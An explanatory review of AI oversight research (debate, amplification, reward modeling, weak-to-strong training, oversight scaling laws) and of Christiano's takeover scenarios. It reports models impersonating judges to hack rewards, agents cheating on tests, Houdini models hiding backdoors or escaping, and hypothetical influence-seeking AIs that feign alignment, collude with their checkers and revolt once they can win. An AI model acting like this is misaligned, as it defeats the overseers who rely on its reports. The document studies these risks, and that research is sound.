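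Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Alice can win if she has a stable argument and can answer every question within it. If Alice is dishonest, Bob can win on average with computing power comparable to hers. As in 2018, the debaters have to be roughly equal, but the judge can be much weaker. In an earlier version, the main theorem had an error in the definition of stability. Three of the authors found and fixed it, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.

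Since this result covers only average performance, Alice could still get away with a rare lie. Buhl (2025) addressed this in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* by requiring that the AI work where people can tolerate some errors. The sketch concerns a superhuman research agent that works inside an AI company and might sabotage research by reporting false results. It also requires that the agent has become good at debate, that doing well at debate implies being mostly honest, and that further training keeps the agent honest while it works. It doesn't require other companies to have similar systems. Many people would also expect a fast takeoff to begin with a research agent inside one company.

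### Debates in front of weaker judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments from 2022 in which short debates did not help people answer questions about a text. Debate did help when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, but training a single model to argue without an opponent brought no such gain.

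Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains why such tests are hard to design. Hiding a text from the judge doesn't reduce the judge's ability to reason, so the test may miss other ways in which a future AI will surpass people. A weaker AI judge has a real disadvantage in ability, but it may be too weak to follow any argument.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, took the second approach and measured the gap. A stronger model proposed solutions to programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and a weaker one judged whether they were correct. The study compared debates with a critic to sessions in which the proposer defended its solution unopposed. The last column of the table shows how many points the critic added to the judge's macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising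 right and wrong solutions.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Points gained from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |
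| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |

Debate worked well across the two widest gaps, but the size of the gap doesn't predict the result, since the first two pairs have almost the same gap and very different gains. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic had to be better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and that the judge had to check what the critic said. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had checked the solution itself 67–82% of the time without a critic and 16–31% of the time with one. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the results fit the idea that a judge must reach some minimum standard.

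A judge below that standard may need the models to cooperate rather than debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports a test in which two models worked through their disagreements step by step instead of trying to defeat each other. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average, but worsened those of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. However, Irving and colleagues had warned in 2018 that if developers rewarded both debaters for seeming honest, the two might agree on the same lie.

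People can be better judges than small AI models. Carro and colleagues had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects in front of human judges, about half of whom began with a false belief about the subject. Debate raised the judges' overall accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer, right or wrong, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Among AI judges with no planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% with debate, while the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The human result is encouraging but modest, because random guessing would score 50% and the judges were still wrong about four times in ten.

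Neither Elasky and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues trained their debaters to persuade the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the reward. Without a critic, the model's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell as it learned to fool the judge. By 30% through training, about 90% of its answers included text that impersonated the judge or the critic. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%.

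Kenton and colleagues then widened the gap by stopping the judge from reasoning before it answered and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words. The model now learned to fool the judge sooner, even with a critic. Extending the debate by letting Alice reply to the critic nearly restored the accuracy that the stronger judge had achieved.

In early trials without a word limit, the game was unfair even though the debaters were equal. The critic learned to write at length and won almost every debate because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues think that unless developers restrict debaters, they will learn to fool today's judges.

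They also suggested that developers might naturally use each generation of AI to judge the next. The 2018 design didn't need this because its judge was a person or a model of a person. Using the previous generation as the judge makes debate depend on small training steps again, since a company that skipped several generations would have a much weaker judge than it had planned for. The company could still train the missing generations itself, even if no one else had comparable systems.

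## OpenAI's 2018 amplification experiments and later tests of capability gaps

Iterated amplification needs a teacher that stays a little ahead of its pupil, whereas debate needs two evenly matched debaters. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, published in October 2018, five months after the debate proposal, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested whether a neural network could learn from a teacher that consisted largely of copies of the network itself. It wasn't obvious that such training would converge, because the teacher would change whenever the network did, and no outside result, such as the winner of a game of Go, would correct them if they drifted.

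### The training loop

The learner, X, answers questions. An expert, H, knows how to split a question into easier ones but can't answer most questions unaided. H asks X a fixed number of subquestions, reading each answer before asking the next, and then gives a final answer. H and X together form the amplified system, and X learns to predict that system's final answers.

Asking the expert to take part in every training example would be far too slow, so a second network, H′, learns to imitate the expert. Four processes run at the same time:

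1. H answers a sample of questions with X's help, and the program records each subquestion and final answer.
2. H′ learns to predict what H did.
3. H′ answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X learns to give the same final answers immediately, without subquestions.

H′ has to keep learning throughout, because X's answers change as X improves and H′ must predict how the expert would respond to them.

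One of the test tasks involves a shuffle, σ, that rearranges 64 items. The question is where an item x ends up after k shuffles. If k is 13, H uses the fact that

σ¹³(x) = σ(σ⁶(σ⁶(x))).

H asks X where six shuffles take x, and X answers y. H asks where six shuffles take y, and X answers z. H then looks up where one shuffle takes z. These lookups are always correct and are H's only direct source of facts about the puzzle.

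At first X answers at random, so H is reliable only for two or three shuffles, which it can answer using lookups alone. Once X learns to give those answers itself, H can combine them to handle four to seven shuffles. Once X has learned those, H can handle eight to fifteen, and so on up to 63. Training includes long and short sequences from the start, but X learns the short ones first because H can't yet answer the long ones reliably.

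### Five puzzles

Christiano and his co-authors used five puzzles of this kind. The expert was a short program that split the questions, not a person.

| Task | What X has to work out | Calls to the expert during training |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | where an item ends up after up to 63 shuffles | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | the value of a variable defined through a chain of other variables | 6,000 |
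| Union find | the label shared by a group of connected points | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | the distance between two points in a network of one-way links | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | the sum of a function over every string that fits a pattern | 10,000 |

For comparison, they trained networks directly on the correct answers. X learned all five tasks, at worst somewhat more slowly than these networks. It needed about twice as much computation per question because the program had to produce its own training answers. A second machine did that work in parallel, so each training step took no longer.

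The number of examples matters more for the method's prospects. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed thousands or tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question. If a human expert had to provide the examples, the smaller number could be expensive but feasible, and the larger number impossible. Christiano and his co-authors expected realistic tasks to need many more examples than these puzzles, but thought that learning to split a problem would usually remain much easier than learning to solve it.

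X also didn't have to follow the expert's method. The splitting only generated training data, and X could find any shortcut that gave the same answers. This makes the trained system fast, but it weakens one of Christiano's earlier arguments. He had hoped that an AI would stay corrigible because people had supervised the individual steps of its reasoning, but X learns only from the final answers. Hubinger later described a version in which the amplified system also inspects the learner whenever the training target changes, which could restore some of that supervision.

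### Limits of the puzzles

The experiments gave no evidence on whether people can break interesting problems into subquestions, because a program did this. The puzzles also had known answers, which made the results easy to check, but amplification is meant for tasks where nobody can produce the answers. The training questions already included every kind of subquestion the expert would ask, whereas in a realistic project the designer would have to work out which kinds to include. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged all these simplifications.

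They argued that real tasks should still be suitable, because the copies of a model don't have to work together efficiently. If ten copies do only 10% better than one, the model still has something to learn from. The copies can work one after another, so a task that is hard to divide among simultaneous workers may still be possible. Unlike employees, the copies also don't compete for promotion. For example, to compare two designs for a public transport system, one copy could estimate construction costs, another could look for groups of passengers whom a design serves badly, and a person could weigh the findings.

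That requires little of any one round, but progress would still stop at an obstruction, a level that amplification can't get past. The puzzles couldn't reveal an obstruction because their designers had chosen problems they knew how to break down completely.

The experiments therefore support the fairly narrow claim that this kind of loop can be stable and efficient. They don't test whether the loop preserves good intentions, which hardly apply to a network that adds up numbers.

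### One learner and a moving target

The 2018 program continuously updated a single learner, X, instead of training a series of learners as ALBA did. Every improvement in X immediately improved the amplified system that X was copying. To keep this process steady, the amplified system consulted an average of X's recent versions, taken over about 1,000 batches of training data, instead of the latest version. This average was the closest equivalent to the previous learner in ALBA's series.

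X was always a little less accurate than its teacher. The teacher needed several correct subanswers at once, so it was slightly less accurate on each level of questions than X was on the level below. Such losses can compound, like the rare errors in ALBA's chain, but in the experiments they were small enough for X to learn even the longest sequences. X also kept training on the easier questions while it learned the harder ones.

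This loop needs small training steps, but the designer doesn't have to impose them. ALBA needed a throttle because a learner trained on rewards might overtake its overseer. A learner that only imitates the amplified system has no comparable way to overtake it, since that system improves only when the learner does. Christiano had warned that merging the generations would make throttling harder, but imitation removes much of the need for it.

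The program also made the puzzles harder during training, increasing their size in steps from 8 up to 64 whenever X reached 85% accuracy on its training data. The networks that trained on correct answers needed this progression too, so the need for it did not come from amplification.

The built-in protection is weaker for today's models. X began by answering at random, so the unaided expert was well ahead of it. A modern language model has already learned a great deal from text before it helps with supervision, possibly more than its first overseer knows about most subjects. When trained to imitate, it may then draw on abilities the overseer never tested. Christiano and his co-authors also expected many important applications to use rewards instead of imitation, which would bring back the problem the throttle was meant to solve.

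None of this requires AI progress in the wider world to be gradual. A laboratory far ahead of everyone else could run the same four processes if it started them while its learner was still weak, or if it had another way to start with a capable overseer.

### Recursive reward modeling

In November 2018, researchers at DeepMind proposed a closely related scheme in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018). It builds on a method in which a person gives feedback on an agent's behaviour, a model learns to predict that feedback, and the agent trains to get a high predicted score. In the recursive version, a first agent, A₁, learns this way on a task that people can judge unaided. A₁ then helps a person judge A₂, A₂ helps with A₃, and so on.

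Training an agent to write fantasy novels would take far too long if a person had to read a whole novel for each training score. AI assistants could summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how each character develops, and the person could use their reports to judge the book. People can train these assistants first, because each does a narrower job than writing a novel.

Leike and colleagues called this a form of iterated amplification that uses reward models in place of imitation. They assumed that, for many tasks people care about, judging a result is easier than producing it. If so, the helper's task can be much easier than the new agent's, so it matters less whether the helper is as capable overall. They also suggested training all the agents together, possibly as copies of one agent, so this scheme doesn't need separate generations either.

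Training with rewards carries a risk that the 2018 puzzles avoided. Leike and colleagues reproduced an experiment in which an agent playing Atari games trained against a reward model that had stopped learning. The agent's predicted score rose while its real score collapsed, because it had found behaviour that the model wrongly rated highly. If people keep giving feedback during training, they can correct such errors as the agent finds them. Even an overseer that starts out good enough therefore has to be updated as the agent learns.

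The evaluation must also cover everything that matters. If nobody checks whether the novel plagiarises another book, the agent may learn to plagiarise. Leike and colleagues proposed having one agent suggest how to divide up the evaluation and another look for what the first had left out. They didn't know whether small mistakes by one agent would grow into larger ones in the next. If the mistakes stayed within bounds, one could argue by induction that the whole chain was aligned, much as Christiano had argued with ALBA's lemmas.

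As with amplification, one team could train every helper itself, so the design depends on task difficulty increasing in small steps, not on gradual AI progress in the wider world.

### Summaries of whole books

OpenAI later tried a version of this that involved people. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes the project, whose team Leike and Christiano managed. A program cut each novel into short passages, and a version of the language model GPT-3 summarised them. The model then summarised groups of summaries until one summary covered the book. At each level, people wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts without reading the whole book. Collecting the same data from people who had read the whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

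More than 5% of the best model's book summaries scored 6 out of 7, as good as some human-written ones, but on average they were much worse than people's. Scores for whole books were lower than for any single step because mistakes at each level carried into the levels above. Training on the upper levels didn't help. A model trained only on the first group of passages and their combined summary did about as well as one trained on every level.

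Some errors came from splitting the book into passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and the model, which saw only that passage, reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also worried that the method might miss themes that build up through details too small to appear in any chapter's summary. The 2018 puzzles avoided these problems because their subquestions contained everything needed to answer them.

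### Is a small gap easier to supervise?

In the early schemes, the teacher is supposed to be at least as capable as the learner. OpenAI's next large test began with a teacher that plainly wasn't. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had a small language model label a set of examples, mistakes included, and trained a larger model on those labels. They measured how much of the larger model's advantage survived:

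performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

The ceiling is the larger model's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

The student models nearly always outperformed their teachers, but the effect of a wider capability gap depended on the task. Burns and colleagues also tested small steps directly by passing the labels up through models of intermediate size.

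| Task | Recovery across different gaps | Effect of intermediate models |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | rose with the student's size, often to more than 50% for the largest | small gain in early tests |
| Chess puzzles | more than 40% across some small gaps, almost none with the smallest teachers | clear gain, especially for large students |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% even across small gaps | no gain in early tests |

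Small steps helped where wide capability gaps had caused the poor results. They did not help on the chatbot task, because even a narrow gap gave poor results there. Of the three tasks, this one is the closest to how companies train their products.

On the language benchmarks, Burns and colleagues got better results than with small steps by training the student to favor its own confident answers when they conflicted with the teacher's labels. Where the capability gap between teacher and student was widest, this raised the share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method is useful if the student knows the right answer and has no reason to hide it, but it would be a poor choice for a student with aims of its own.

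The models had also been trained on a great deal of human writing before the test, so the larger ones had encountered examples of people performing these tasks well. A superhuman model might not have encountered examples of what its overseers wanted, and Burns and colleagues warned that its knowledge could be harder to draw out.

### When several small steps beat one

The most detailed attempt to measure the effect of a capability gap involves models that try to beat their overseers. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play four games in which a Guard tries to stop or catch a Houdini. They gave each model one Elo rating as a Guard, E_G, and another as a Houdini, E_H. The Guard's chance of winning is

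p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance, and a Guard 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on which answers people prefer. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model was good enough to play at all, then rise roughly in a straight line, and level off once play was nearly perfect. A simple counting game fitted this pattern.

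| Game | What the Guard does | Who gained more from greater general ability | Estimated success across a 400-point gap in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | finds the hidden enemy in a group of players | Guards | 13.5% |
| Debate | judges which of two debaters is right | Guards, while debaters hardly improved | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | spots a hidden fault in a program | Houdinis | 10.0% |
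| Wargames | stops an AI from escaping a fictional company | Guards, while Houdinis hardly improved | 9.4% |

The figures in the last column are already based on the best number of steps for each game, and success generally falls further as the capability gap widens. Debate looks much safer than the other games only because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time.

The Backdoor Code result is less worrying than it appears. Stronger Houdinis more often produced a program that still worked after they tampered with it, but once they had a working backdoor, they were no better at hiding it from the Guard.

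Engels and colleagues used the ratings to calculate what would happen if developers crossed a wide gap in stages, with each model that passed inspection becoming the next Guard. Suppose skill rises point for point with general ability on both sides, and a Guard has a head start of b points over a Houdini of the same general ability. If developers split a total gap of Δ into n equal steps, the chance that every step succeeds is

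P = [1 / (1 + 10^((Δ/n − b)/400))]ⁿ.

The next table applies this formula to a gap of 800 points, with three made-up head starts.

| Guard's head start | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 400 points | 9% | 25% | 33% | 27% |
| 800 points | 50% | 83% | 88% | 87% |

Without a head start, taking smaller steps makes the Guard less likely to succeed. Its chance of winning each round is no better than even, however small the step, so it would win ten rounds in a row at most about once in 1,000 attempts. With a head start, splitting the gap helps a great deal at first, but eventually the extra rounds add more risk of failure than the narrower gaps remove.

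Raising capability slowly keeps the gap between overseer and model small, but a small gap isn't enough if an overseer tends to lose even to an equally capable model. Amplification is meant to give the overseer the advantage it lacks. The size of that advantage, and whether it grows or shrinks as models improve, matters as much as the size of each increase in capability.

In the three games where Guards gained more from general ability than Houdinis did, the best number of steps increased with the capability gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best over a middle range of gaps. At larger gaps, one step was better because the Houdinis had become so strong at the game relative to their general ability.

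The multi-step results are calculations, because Engels and colleagues ran only single rounds. The formula treats the rounds as independent, though a Guard that misses something may pass the same weakness on to its successor. It also treats any single failure as final. If Christiano was right about the basin of corrigibility, some early failures would be recoverable. The Houdinis misbehaved because the researchers instructed them to, and a model that had learned during training to deceive might misbehave differently.

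### Chains of teachers in 2026

More recent work casts doubt on how widely the chess result applies. In *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems. A student model wrote a solution, and a teacher model scored each piece of text by how likely it would have been to write that piece itself. In some runs, a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher taught the final student directly. In others, it taught a slightly larger model, which taught a larger one, and so on.

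| Student's size | Accuracy with the smallest model as direct teacher | Accuracy after a chain of teachers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 61.4% | 60.4% |
| 7 billion | 72.7% | 70.0–71.3% |
| 14 billion | 77.7% | 76.8% |

All five chains ended up performing worse than direct teaching, as did three more that used a variant of the method, though the differences are small. Longer chains did slightly worse than shorter ones.

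A teacher closer in capability to the student could still produce better results. The 14-billion-parameter student reached 87.3% with a teacher of its own size that had trained on correct answers. In the chains, the closer teachers had learned only from weaker ones, so each link narrowed the gap without adding anything new for the student to learn. One such teacher scored 53.0%, well above the original teacher's 39.8%, but its student did worse than the original teacher's student.

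Christiano's scheme amplifies each model before distilling it. Neither Bao and colleagues nor Burns and colleagues amplified the models in their chains, so their results are evidence about distillation alone. Christiano never expected distillation alone to make a chain improve.

Bao and colleagues did find one method that became much worse as the gap widened. When students first spent a round imitating the smallest teacher's solutions, their best scores after further training fell by 6.6 points for the 3-billion-parameter student, 15.7 for the 7-billion and 19.4 for the 14-billion. Imitation had pulled every student down to nearly the teacher's level. The 2018 loop avoided this because its learner was not more capable than its teacher to begin with.

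Results can also vary widely with the training method when the capability gap stays the same. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents look for better methods for a single pair of models, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. Two researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap on a test of predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. The agents recovered 97% within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

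The same problem had seemed hard to solve in 2023, so a poor result across a capability gap may reflect the method more than the gap. But another of the agents' leading ideas gave no clear improvement when Wen and colleagues tried it on a much larger production model. They thought they might have failed to draw out the model's knowledge. The agents also found ways to cheat on the tests, which is a concern in research meant to help people supervise AI.

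Another approach is to give the overseer less to judge. *FormalJudge* (2026) reports that language models used as judges became less accurate at detecting deception as the agents they monitored grew larger, and that asking the judges to reason step by step didn't reliably help. When a judge only had to extract simple facts, which a logic program then combined, accuracy stayed above 90%. A judge with 7 billion parameters could even check an agent with 72 billion.

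This division of labour resembles the 2018 puzzles, in which a program could split every question and combine the answers. It works across a wide capability gap because, as in the puzzles, somebody has already worked out which small facts settle the question. Finding those facts may be most of the work in a transport plan or a piece of AI research.

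## What failure looks like, 2019, and the later turn to worst-case guarantees

Most of these tests used tasks whose answers somebody already knew. In *What failure looks like* (March 2019), Christiano considered what would happen if AI took over work that nobody can check, before anyone had solved alignment. He described two failures that can both happen while AI improves gradually. He thought the outcome probably wouldn't resemble the popular picture of a malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone.

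### Getting what people can measure

Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A political campaign can test many messages on a voter, Bob, and keep whichever makes him most likely to vote for Alice. It can't use the same method to help Bob work out whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants. Christiano expected machine learning to widen the gap between these two kinds of goal, because it can search through far more strategies than people can.

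| Who relies on the measure | What they can measure | What Christiano thought might eventually happen |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | profit | they manipulate customers, capture regulators, extort and steal |
| Investors | wealth on paper | their advisers trick them into thinking their money has had an effect |
| Police | complaints, and how safe people say they feel | they hide failures, suppress complaints and coerce citizens |
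| Legislators | whether they seem to be solving problems | they tell persuasive stories that stop people from seeing what is wrong |

People would fix the early problems. If a city rewards a policing AI for reducing reported burglaries, and the AI makes burglaries harder to report, the city can survey residents instead. If the AI then learns to reassure residents rather than protect them, the city can hire auditors. Eventually, though, choosing a good measure becomes too complicated for people, so they hand that job to AI as well, and that AI also needs an objective.

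There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really would get richer for a while, and experts could disagree in good faith about whether the AI systems' goals were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals economically and militarily.

A gradual takeoff gives this failure time to develop. People would have years of experience with slightly weaker systems, but that experience helps only if they can see the harm, and the systems would be getting better at making results look good.

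Christiano still expected this to take little calendar time. In the comments on *What failure looks like* (paulfchristiano, 2019), he said that possibly catastrophic AI would probably come only shortly before an explosion in technology. He wrote that if there is a Dyson sphere (a vast array of solar collectors around the sun) in 2050, it isn't clear that anyone will care what happened in 2048.

### Systems that seek influence

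The other failure begins with a system that seeks influence for its own sake. Such a system would do well in training because doing its job well gains it more influence. An accounting AI aimed at accurate accounts and one aimed at controlling the company's money will both keep accurate accounts, as long as doing so keeps them in use.

Christiano didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. He worried because many different goals give a system a reason to seek influence, while only a narrow range of goals match what its designers intended. But training changes a system gradually, which somewhat reassured him, because the system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from scheming.

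That reassurance depends on small training steps, and Christiano immediately qualified it. Once a system is sophisticated enough, a slightly stronger desire for influence can raise its score as much as a slightly better understanding of its job. While that understanding is still imperfect, training doesn't favor improving it over strengthening the desire for influence. Small steps might therefore delay the problem without preventing it.

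Christiano compared efforts to find and remove influence-seeking systems to an immune system. These efforts require knowing something the influence-seeking systems don't. When AI can outthink people, people will have to automate the search. But if they use machine learning to do so, the searching systems may come to seek influence too.

At first, influence-seeking systems mostly make themselves useful. A few may fail badly, such as an automated company that takes its customers' money and disappears. People learn from these cases, but if they are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade governments to pay for an expensive solution.

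An invented example shows how a sudden collapse could follow steady change. Suppose people could recover if up to 30% of the world's automated systems failed together, and the share controlled by influence-seeking systems rises from zero by 5 percentage points a year. A revolt would fail during the first six years, so those systems have good reason to keep working normally until the seventh, when a revolt could succeed. Christiano thought the collapse would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would fail, and the disruption would push others into unfamiliar conditions, causing more failures.

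It could also happen quietly. Generals might give an order and find that nobody carries it out, then discover that the systems they would use to respond don't follow their commands either.

The researcher Carl Shulman complained that Christiano's wording made readers think his scenarios didn't involve robot armies taking over. Christiano agreed that he had understated how bad the end would be. He expected AI systems to take over before their armies could defeat a united humanity, because there would be easier ways to win. But he didn't expect killer robots to be an early problem if developers failed only at specifying goals. Developers could train AI to avoid actions whose results look unacceptable on video, and the videos might still look fine after people had lost control.

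### What better oversight could prevent

Amplification and debate most directly target the measurement failure. If a person with AI assistants can judge whether a policing plan will prevent crime, the city doesn't have to reward its AI for reducing complaints.

Influence-seeking is harder to deal with this way, because a system that seeks influence can earn excellent scores even from a perfect judge. In a 2018 interview, Christiano divided the overseers' work into scoring a learner's behaviour and making sure it also behaves well in situations outside its training. He said researchers understood the second part less well.

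He also wanted the capability gap to be small. He imagined a team of 20 AIs overseeing one that was only slightly smarter. By "slightly" he meant that the team was "one gradient step behind", which is a single small adjustment in training. Nobody outside the laboratory needs to own AIs like those on the team.

Christiano again relied on small steps when Shulman asked about AI that tampers with its own cameras. He replied that most ways of tampering pass through intermediate stages in which a weaker AI could spot the signs and give a low score. He thought this protection would eventually fail, but quite late.

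Christiano said both failures would be worse if progress was fast, but he was worried even if people had several years. If takeoff was fast enough, he expected something closer to the popular picture of AI catastrophe, with the same basic problems occurring inside one laboratory instead of across the world. He told Wei Dai that he had described something close to business as usual so that people could separate doubts about fast takeoff from doubts about whether there was any risk. The gradual takeoff in *What failure looks like* is therefore a setting he chose, and his case for better oversight doesn't depend on it.

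### What Christiano expected in 2018 and 2019

In the 2018 interview, Christiano said it sounded plausible that AI would go from having very significant economic effects to doing everything in about two years. He gave a 15% chance that AI would make human labour obsolete within ten years, and a 35% chance within twenty. He put the chance of a single developer gaining a decisive strategic advantage at perhaps one in four or one in three, while people who expected a fast takeoff might say two in three. He said that with odds like these, everyone should be willing to pursue policies that work either way.

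Christiano thought a gradual takeoff would make safety harder in one respect. A developer far ahead of everyone else could limit its AI to tasks that are easy to supervise, but if it were surrounded by other powerful AI systems, it would need safe AI for whatever tasks people wanted done. But a gradual takeoff would also give people time to learn. He compared it to pressing a new button every day, where a mistake makes for a bad day but the world doesn't end until somebody presses the 60th button.

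Influence-seeking systems would make the first 59 presses less informative, because people would learn only how those systems behave when a revolt can't succeed.

The argument for a fast takeoff that Christiano found most persuasive was that AI might improve quickly even without a sudden jump. He reckoned that brain size increases roughly tenfold from crows to primates, and tenfold again from primates to humans. If AI became equivalent to an animal with a brain twice as large every three months, each tenfold increase would take about 3.3 doublings, or ten months. AI could then go from the level of a crow to that of a human in 20 months. Its developer might keep the last nine months of progress secret, in which case people outside would see an abrupt change.

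By August 2019 he was cautiously optimistic about alignment. He told AI Impacts that failure to align AI reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%, though he called this "kind of a random number". He thought there was at least a one-in-three chance of solving the problem completely on paper before anyone builds the AI. In 2021 he told Filan that the expected loss was 10% to 20%.

Christiano was optimistic largely because several things would all have to go wrong. Alignment may not be a serious problem, ordinary effort may solve it, researchers may find a solution in advance, or people may refuse to build AI that they can't align. If each of these hopes had an independent 50% chance of failing, all four would fail about 6% of the time. He pointed out that they aren't independent, since a society too incompetent to solve the problem may also be too incompetent to refrain from building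 unaligned AI. But partial successes in several areas could together be enough.

He also expected each generation of AI to help with the next. MIRI had argued that evolution selected people for reproductive success without making that their goal. Christiano responded by imagining someone deliberately breeding an animal slightly smarter than a person and very friendly, which he thought might well work. MIRI's researchers replied that the animal might not stay friendly after its intelligence or circumstances changed radically. Christiano didn't think it had to, because the animal could help breed a slightly smarter friendly one.

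This plan needs small steps and a reliable first generation, but it implies little about how fast the economy changes. Christiano named one observation that would count against his optimism: an AI behaving well only so that it can betray people later, despite modest efforts to prevent this.

When Filan interviewed him, Christiano's default picture of failure was still close to the measurement failure. He compared humanity to a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates, sees nothing happen, and can't find out whom to hold responsible. He thought violent conflict could follow if people pushed back hard.

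### Checking each AI with its predecessors

Others linked oversight to gradual progress more directly than Christiano had. In late 2019 Matthew Barnett, who wrote about AI on LessWrong, argued that many approaches to alignment depend heavily on whether takeoff is continuous, by which he meant that no single project suddenly produces an AI far more competent than any before it.

Barnett considered an AI that pretends to be aligned while it is weak and turns on people once they can no longer stop it. If one AI might suddenly become far more powerful than everything else, its developers have to get its values right the first time. In a continuous takeoff, he argued, each new AI will be only slightly better than the ones before it, including those that monitor it, so it won't have more power than all the earlier systems and people combined. They can shut it down when it misbehaves. He expected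 the result to look more like a bad product launch, such as that of Windows Vista, than a takeover.

One reader replied that an AI has no reason to rebel by itself if it can't win that way. Instead, it can quietly join the earlier systems, try to make later ones share its aims, and wait. If the usual way of building AI produces misaligned systems, most of the systems doing the checking will eventually be misaligned too. The reader noted that iterated amplification resembles Barnett's strategy and thought it could plausibly work, but said a naive version wouldn't solve this problem.

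Another reader described how companies could reach that point even if they knew about the danger. Each misaligned AI still follows most instructions, earns its owner a lot of money and adds only a little to the world's risk. So every company has a reason to deploy one more, and eventually the systems can take over together.

Barnett answered that some AIs would try to rebel and fail before any succeeded, and that people could learn from those attempts. He wasn't recommending this as a safety standard. His answer works if some systems are reckless or misjudge their chances, but it is much less reassuring if the first systems capable of planning a revolt can also tell when one would fail.

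Barnett's argument explicitly depends on gradual progress in the world, because he compares a new AI's power with that of everyone and everything else. Amplification depends on a small gap between a learner's ability and its overseer's, which a laboratory can maintain by itself. But the objection about misaligned checkers applies to both. A chain of 20 small steps offers little protection if the system at step 5 already seeks influence and then judges the system at step 6. Amplification answers this objection better only if its overseers can detect such a system during training, when developers can go back to an earlier version and find out what went wrong.

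### Methods with no plausible story of failure

In 2021 Christiano made this sort of objection part of his research method. He would think of a way to train an AI, then try to tell a plausible story in which it produced a dangerously misaligned system. If he could, he changed the training method and tried again. The story could be unlikely, as long as it was consistent with what researchers knew about machine learning.

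ARC used this approach from its first year. In December 2021, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu published ARC's first major report, on a problem they called eliciting latent knowledge. The aim is to get an AI to tell people what it knows, even when they can't check whether its answer is true.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the cameras will show after each possible action, and chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. A thief might steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict the video correctly, the AI may have to represent that the camera is pointed at a picture, but people who watch the video would see only a diamond.

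Suppose the developers train a component, called a reporter, to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" They use examples where they know the answer. Two very different reporters could learn to answer all of these correctly:

| What happens | Reporter that says what the AI knows | Reporter that predicts what a person would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe and people can see it | yes | yes |
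| A thief takes it in view of the camera | no | no |
| A thief takes it and fools the camera | no | yes |

The developers can't correct the second reporter with examples like the last row, because they would wrongly label those examples "yes" too. This is a version of ALBA's problem of informed oversight, in which the overseer has to know what the learner knows. It also explains how the measurement failure could stay hidden while every video looked fine.

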